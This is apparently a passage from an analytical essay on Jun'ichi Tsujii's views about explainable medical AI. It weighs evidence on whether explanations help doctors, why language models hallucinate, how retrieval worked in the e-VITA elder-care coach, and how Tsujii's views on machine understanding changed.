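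Both papers dealt with text and older kinds of network. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raised a problem closer to medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map may highlight the right part of a chest X-ray without showing what in that area the model responded to, or whether its response made sense. Doctors tend to assume that the model relied on the same feature they would have. Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that current explanation methods cannot justify trust in an individual decision. They recommended thorough testing on varied patients instead, and saw explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

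MIXTURE partly avoids this problem. Uegami and colleagues also criticise heat maps for leaving too much to interpretation. Their model reports "dense fibrosis" where a heat map would show only a red patch, and the pathologist can check this against the tile. But the network that identifies dense fibrosis is still a black box, so the explanation covers only the step from findings to diagnosis.

Tsujii could accept much of what Ghassemi and colleagues say about testing. But he would object that tests cover only the patients and conditions someone thought to include, and that a doctor still has to decide about the patient in front of them.

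### Do explanations help doctors?

In a 2025 summary sheet, NEDO predicts that AI that gives its reasons will win doctors' trust, and that trainees using it will come close to the skill of experienced doctors. The evidence is an experiment by the Institute of Science Tokyo and GE HealthCare Japan. Doctors read MRI scans for liver cancer without AI, with an AI that gave only its estimate of malignancy, and with an AI that also gave reasons. The reasons used the vocabulary of a standard reporting system for liver scans, for example that a tumour was large and lit up strongly when the contrast agent arrived. According to NEDO, the estimate helped slightly on its own and markedly when it came with reasons.

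This is the comparison Tsujii's argument needs, but NEDO does not report how many doctors took part or how large either gain was. AuntMinnie's *Explainable DL MRI model shows promise diagnosing liver cancer* gives numbers for a similar test elsewhere. Two readers recognised 86% and 89% of the definite liver cancers with an explainable AI, up from 72% and 74% without any AI, and had no more false alarms. Because the test did not include an AI without explanations, some or all of the improvement could have come from the AI's diagnosis alone.

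Tirtha Chanda and colleagues separated the two in a study published in 2025. They asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose images of moles and melanomas with an ordinary AI and with one that gave explanations in dermatological terms. The explanations, which were much like those in the liver experiment, raised accuracy by a modest 2.8 percentage points.

Doctors also need help when the AI is wrong, and the evidence on this is worse for Tsujii. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Advice from deliberately flawed models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia based on old age, lowered it by 11.3 points. With heat maps the drop was 9.1 points, a difference that could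 easily be due to chance.

The flawed models were a medical version of the blurred backgrounds. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, and most clinicians did not draw the right conclusion. Verbal reasons or a list of named findings might work better, but a test would have to include wrong advice, because an increase in doctors' trust would not show whether they had become better at judging when to trust the AI.

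Explanations may be more useful for teaching. The Chubu University group built an app that uses attention maps to train people to diagnose eye disease. According to NEDO, learners who used it improved by about 19 percentage points compared with learners who did not. This is some evidence for the human half of coevolution, though learners given a good textbook might also have done better than those without the app.

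### Two imperfect kinds of judgement

By 2024, Tsujii was putting more weight on the faults of human judgement. In *Human-Centered AI* (2024), he notes that people base decisions on a small part of the available information and favour whatever fits what they already believe. Pathologists make errors of judgement too. AIRC slides on the pathology project (2020) compare four pathologists with image-analysis software at estimating the share of cancer cells in tissue. The pathologists were off by 11 to 22% on average and the software by 3%, although the comparison covered only cases where the software had worked well.

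Tsujii wants people and AI to make up for each other's weaknesses, rather than have people simply supervise AI, and he needs explanation and control for that purpose. A made-up example shows how much depends on the explanation. Suppose a doctor and an AI each get 10% of yes-or-no diagnoses wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong in 1% of cases, and they will disagree in 18%. If the doctor settles those disagreements no better than by tossing a coin, the final error rate is 1% + 9% = 10%, the same as the doctor's alone. If explanations help the doctor choose correctly in 80% of them, the error rate falls to 4.6%. In practice the mistakes will overlap, especially when the AI learned from doctors' labels, which reduces the possible gain.

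Tsujii also warns that the two can make each other worse. Software that selects information to suit a person's tastes already reinforces the habit of looking for agreement, and he expects AI that writes fluently to have even more influence.

This view makes him uneasy with the slogan "human-centred AI". He accepted it without much thought when he represented the Science Council of Japan at a G7 preparatory meeting in Paris in 2019. Later he noticed that some people took it to mean humans stand above AI and must manage it. He wonders whether this reading owes something to Christianity, and says it feels odd to someone from a culture that readily sees intelligence in animals and even spirits in objects. The cultural explanation is speculative. His more practical point is that humans have conflicting values and interests, so the slogan does not settle whose judgement the AI should follow.

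He finds the term "trustworthy AI" similarly loose, because it means different things in different fields and cultures. At a conference on AI standards that AIST hosted in July 2024, participants debated how far rules should vary between regions and applications. When someone asked whether comprehensive regulation like the EU's AI Act was feasible, a large majority said no.

Tsujii criticises the Act for focusing mainly on risk and on protecting EU citizens from it. He agrees that the risks need discussion, but thinks policy should also count the harm from human error that AI could prevent. His criticism of the Act's emphasis is fair, but the Act does require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interpret its output, override it and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. This is close to what Tsujii asks for in a hospital.

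## Separating fluent language from checked knowledge

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, can justify a diagnosis far more fluently than an attention map can, but what it writes may be false. In *ChatGPT革命* ("ChatGPT Revolution", 2023), Tsujii attributes such errors to a confusion between two uses of language models. People use them both to produce natural text and to look up facts, but their basic training is only for producing natural text.

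### How a natural sentence can be false

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. After "The capital of the UK is", "London" should get a higher probability than "Paris". Tsujii notes that such probabilities capture grammar and some knowledge of the world. "People eat apples" is more probable than "people apples eat" because of English word order, and more probable than "apples eat people" because apples don't eat. People can therefore mistake a language model for a store of knowledge.

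"Drug X is effective for disease Z" and "Mr X is the president of company Y" are natural sentences whether or not they are true. When users asked ChatGPT about someone's career, it might name the wrong employer or credit the person with other people's work. Sometimes it described people who did not exist.

The reason lies in what the training measures. For a text made up of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

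L = −Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each next word the author wrote. The formula does not depend on whether the author was right.

Suppose the words "Drug X is" occur ten times in the training text. The next word is "effective" seven times, in early reports and advertisements, and "useless" three times, in articles about a large later trial that settled the question. A model that gives "effective" a probability of 70% and "useless" 30% has an average loss of 0.61 on this word, the lowest possible. A model that matched the trial's result more closely, giving "useless" 90% and "effective" 10%, would have a loss of 1.64, so training would push it back towards the false answer. If the text never mentions the drug, the model has to rely on sentences about similar drugs, many of which will call them effective.

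Frequency and truth often coincide, as they do for London, so the problem is easy to overlook. Tsujii also points out that text that may be untrue is still useful for learning natural language. A developer who wants fluency therefore has a reason to keep text that an encyclopaedia editor would throw out.

Junichiro Niimi of Meijo University goes further in *大規模言語モデルの構造的問題としてのハルシネーションの不可避性についての一考察*, a paper on why hallucination is unavoidable. Niimi argues that a model learns how words depend on one another and picks up knowledge only as a by-product, and that it will always produce some false statements because nobody can separate the two inside it. If Niimi is right, the separation has to happen outside the model, as Tsujii proposes. But a model that only has to rephrase a checked passage will still bring to the task everything else it absorbed in training.

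### The e-VITA coach

Tsujii proposes leaving the wording to the language model and taking the facts from a separate knowledge store. His example is e-VITA, which European and Japanese researchers developed together to coach older people on their health. Users talk to it through devices such as a small humanoid robot, a hologram or a tablet (Naccarelli, D’Agresti and colleagues, *Empowering Smart Aging*, 2024). According to Tsujii, e-VITA's knowledge store consists of guidelines from bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Harvard Medical School. The coach takes its information only from these guidelines, and ChatGPT makes the replies sound natural and shortens long explanations.

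Jokinen, Deryagina and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and RAG Approach for Conversational Coaching*, give more detail. A question passes through these steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the question into text, and a translation program puts it into English.
2. A dialogue program tries to match it to one of 304 kinds of request. If the program is at least 70% confident of a match, it follows a dialogue that the developers have scripted.
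3. Otherwise the system searches documents that the project's experts have chosen. The developers have cut these into short passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that software can find the ones closest in meaning to the question.
4. ChatGPT receives the question and the passages, with instructions to answer in three or four sentences, use only the documents and make nothing up.
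5. The translation program puts the answer into the user's language, and the device reads it aloud.

Steps 3 and 4 are retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a language model relevant documents when a question is asked so that it answers from them. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (2025), a study of AI in neurology, uses the term "knowledge store" for the place the documents come from. Tsujii expected companies to build many such systems, with their internal documents or a web search as the store. He accepts that a web search can bring in misinformation, and suggests restricting it to reliable sites and showing the source next to the answer. This provides some traceability, because a user can open the source and check the answer against it.

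Jokinen and colleagues expect their instructions to "eliminate the risk of hallucinations", which is too optimistic because instructions only affect the probabilities of the model's next words. They also set the model to favour the most probable words, which makes its answers more consistent, but the most probable word can be false, as with drug X. The translation steps add another risk because neural translation can leave out information, as Tsujii complains. Losing the word "not" from a guideline could make it dangerous.

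The European and Japanese versions also differed, because the ethics committees disagreed about letting participants talk to ChatGPT directly. If a European user said "Activate artificial intelligence", the coach still answered from the chosen documents. In Japan the same words connected the user to ChatGPT, and the designers relied on users to remember that its answers might be false. Tsujii's description therefore fits the European version better. The difference would have allowed a useful comparison of errors with and without the chosen documents, and Naccarelli and colleagues say the project was discussing one. But Jokinen and colleagues give no error rate for either version.

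Relying on users' caution may be risky with a friendly robot. In his 2024 essay, Tsujii reports that older Japanese users tended to treat the robot coach as a partner. They told it what they had done, hoped for praise and forgave its misunderstandings.

About 140 people in Germany, France, Italy and Japan used e-VITA for around six months in the trial, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. Compared with a control group, users improved on scales of physical performance, depression and loneliness. Quality of life, the trial's planned main outcome, did not change on a standard questionnaire. CORDIS's *Virtual coach encourages healthy independent living* adds that the improvements appeared in most but not all study centres, and that local carers supported the users. The trial tested the coach, sensors and support together and had no group whose coach lacked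 a knowledge store, so it can't show whether the store made the advice more accurate.

### What retrieval does to errors in medical answers

The systematic review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (2026) found that retrieval is the most widely studied remedy for hallucination in healthcare AI, appearing in 18 of the studies the review covered.

The effects of retrieval vary a great deal. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (2026) summarises three comparisons. Wada and colleagues asked a model about the contrast agents that radiologists use, and retrieval eliminated its hallucinations. Xu and colleagues found that retrieval cut hallucinations by more than 40% in answers about public health. But when Rewthamrongsris and colleagues asked three commercial models about antibiotics for preventing infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, retrieval left one model's accuracy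 about the same and lowered that of the other two. Passages on related subjects may have displaced correct answers that the models would have given without retrieval.

A correct source doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) notes that reliability also depends on how developers divide the documents into passages. For example, a guideline might tell older people to drink at least a litre and a half a day, then add in the next paragraph that people with heart failure should ask their doctor first. If the system retrieves only the first paragraph, it can repeat that paragraph accurately and still harm someone with heart failure.

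The model may also misstate a passage when it shortens it. Tsujii noted in 2024 that when language models summarise scientific papers, they often make mistakes that a specialist would recognise. He wants people to check any summary that matters, but an older person asking a robot about sleep cannot do that.

In *RAG in clinical practice*, a study from a hospital in Seoul, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) put the same question to a clinical retrieval system 100 times at each of several conversation lengths. Hallucinations appeared in 5% of the answers with no earlier conversation and in 40% after ten earlier exchanges, which is the most worrying result for a coach. The earlier exchanges may have caused the system to retrieve worse passages, or the model to rely less on good ones. In either case, checking the documents more carefully would not have solved the problem.

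If someone asked a coach one factual question a day for six months, about 9 of the 180 answers would be false at a 5% error rate, and 72 at a 40% error rate. These rates come from one question and one system, so they aren't estimates for e-VITA. But e-VITA also gave ChatGPT the earlier conversation, as a personal coach more or less has to. A developer could clear the history before every factual question, but the coach would then forget, for example, that the user had mentioned heart failure a minute earlier.

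### Passive models

In 2024 Tsujii described systems like ChatGPT as passive, meaning that they accept their training text without checking whether it is true or ethically acceptable. His evidence is how much developers have to add from outside. They clean the training data, filter the output, supply checked documents through retrieval, and use alignment training to adjust the model's behaviour to fit human values.

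In one form of alignment training, people compare several outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Tsujii's 2023 essay cites an OpenAI result in which a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way satisfied users better than one with 175 billion weights that was not. People can reject a false answer only if they recognise that it is false, so the training may also reward answers that merely sound right. Tsujii's own objection is that the people comparing outputs have to apply the same values, and he doubts that a single organisation should decide what those values are.

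Tsujii's argument that a model is passive because it relies on outside help is weak. Medical students also learn from books that other people have selected and from teachers who correct them, but this doesn't mean that doctors can't examine a claim. Alignment training also changes the model's weights, so its effects become part of the model.

Developers have also worked on getting models to check what they produce. *AGIとは？* (2026) ("What is AGI?"), an article in AIST's online magazine based on an interview with AIRC's director Yasuhiro Katagiri, reports a series of new methods for checking generated answers and much stronger logical reasoning than a few years ago. "Passive" still fairly describes the basic training, in which a false sentence counts as much as a true one, but it doesn't describe everything a finished system can do.

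### Tsujii changes his mind

In 2023 Tsujii denied that language models understand. He wrote that they could not judge whether a text was true, or analyse the things it described and create new knowledge from them. In his view, people had understood the real world and put that understanding into words, and the models only manipulated this "shadow world" of words. He thought it was hype to call ChatGPT a first step towards superintelligence.

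Tsujii noted researchers' finding that a very large model could take a worked solution to an arithmetic problem and apply the same steps to a similar one. This ability reportedly appeared only in models with more than 100 billion weights, and he admitted that nobody could explain why.

By 2024 he was using "artificial general intelligence" as an ordinary label for systems like ChatGPT, though he had earlier listed the term among the hype. He went much further in *言語処理から見たマルチモーダルAI* (2025) ("Multimodal AI from the perspectives of Natural Language Processing and Machine Translation"). There he writes, without mentioning his earlier denial, that language models have clearly shown an ability to understand. He says they hold abstract knowledge about a huge range of situations and can apply it to the particular situation in a text, which he regards as a general intellectual ability at the root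 of human intelligence.

His evidence comes from translation. He gave a language model the Japanese sentence *tēburu no ue no ranpu o keshite kudasai*, which asks someone to turn off a lamp. *Ue* can mean "on" or "above", and the sentence doesn't show which. The model wrote "the lamp on the table". Tsujii then told it that the lamp was hanging from the ceiling, and it changed "on" to "above". When he asked why, it explained how the two words generally differ and applied the difference to this lamp.

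He also tried a story in which men break into a house where women live. Japanese has different words for a male and a female "they". If the story ended with "they" taking the money and leaving, the model used the male word, and if it ended with "they" calling the police, it used the female one. Its output also described the English as poor. When Tsujii asked for a clearer version, the new text referred to the men as "intruders", a word his text did not contain.

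For someone with Tsujii's history, this is a big concession. Translation researchers had long treated translation based on understanding as almost taboo, because an earlier generation had tried it and given up. Now a system not built specifically for translation was using context in a way that rule-writers had tried and failed to capture.

The evidence, though, is a few trials with no count of failures. A sceptic could also say that "hanging" and "above" often appear together in text, as do "intruders" and mentions of stolen money.

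Tsujii also changed what he meant by "understanding". In 2023 he mostly asked whether a model could judge the truth of a text, and in 2025 whether it could work out the situation a text describes. If he had told the model that the lamp was hanging when it was standing on the table, the model would presumably still have written "above". So a model can pass his 2025 test and still be passive in his 2024 sense.

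In 2025 Tsujii still finds that the main thing language models lack is a link from words to perception and action. To move an apple from a table to a shelf, a robot has to connect the word "apple" with a typical shape, colour and weight, then find the particular apple in front of it. A translation system that hears a teacher say "stop it" has to recognise from sight and sound that the pupils are chatting. Tsujii expects progress first in applications with a limited range of situations. He thinks a language model joined to senses and actions would be the ultimate form of AI.

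### New knowledge and proof checkers

Tsujii claimed in 2023 that language models cannot create new knowledge, and mathematics is one way to test that claim. In the September 2026 interview for AIST's magazine, Katagiri says that models can now solve problems that trouble top mathematicians. Tsujii does not discuss such results in his essays, so the comparison is not his.

A correct solution to a previously unsolved problem is new knowledge, so a model that finds one does what Tsujii said it could not. He had already moved away from that claim in 2025, when he listed new scientific hypotheses among the things models could produce. But in 2023 he had specifically denied that a model could create knowledge based on its own value judgements. If a person chooses the problem or steers the work, a solution doesn't settle whether a model can do that.

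Mathematicians can check such a solution in a way that fits his view much better. They can have the proof written in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and a computer checks that it does. "The sum of two odd numbers is odd" sounds as natural as "the sum of two odd numbers is even". But (2m + 1) + (2n + 1) = 2(m + n + 1), which is even, so Lean will accept a proof only of the true sentence. The certainty comes from an explicit checker, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

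Lean can certify a result that nobody knew before, because it contains rules for checking results. e-VITA's knowledge store contains only statements that people have already checked, so a coach that keeps to it cannot tell anyone anything that isn't already known. Medicine has no rules like Lean's for checking a claim such as "drug X is effective for disease Z", which has to be tested by giving the drug to patients.

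A proof checker also separates trusting a result from seeing the grounds for it, two things Tsujii usually joins. Someone reading a million-line proof at one line a second, day and night, would need more than eleven days to finish. Once a computer had checked every step, mathematicians could rely on the theorem before they had followed the argument.

Katagiri's assessment also makes Tsujii's talk of hype look dated, at least for mathematics. But Katagiri still expects human-level general intelligence to take a long time, partly because physical work requires better robots as well as better reasoning.
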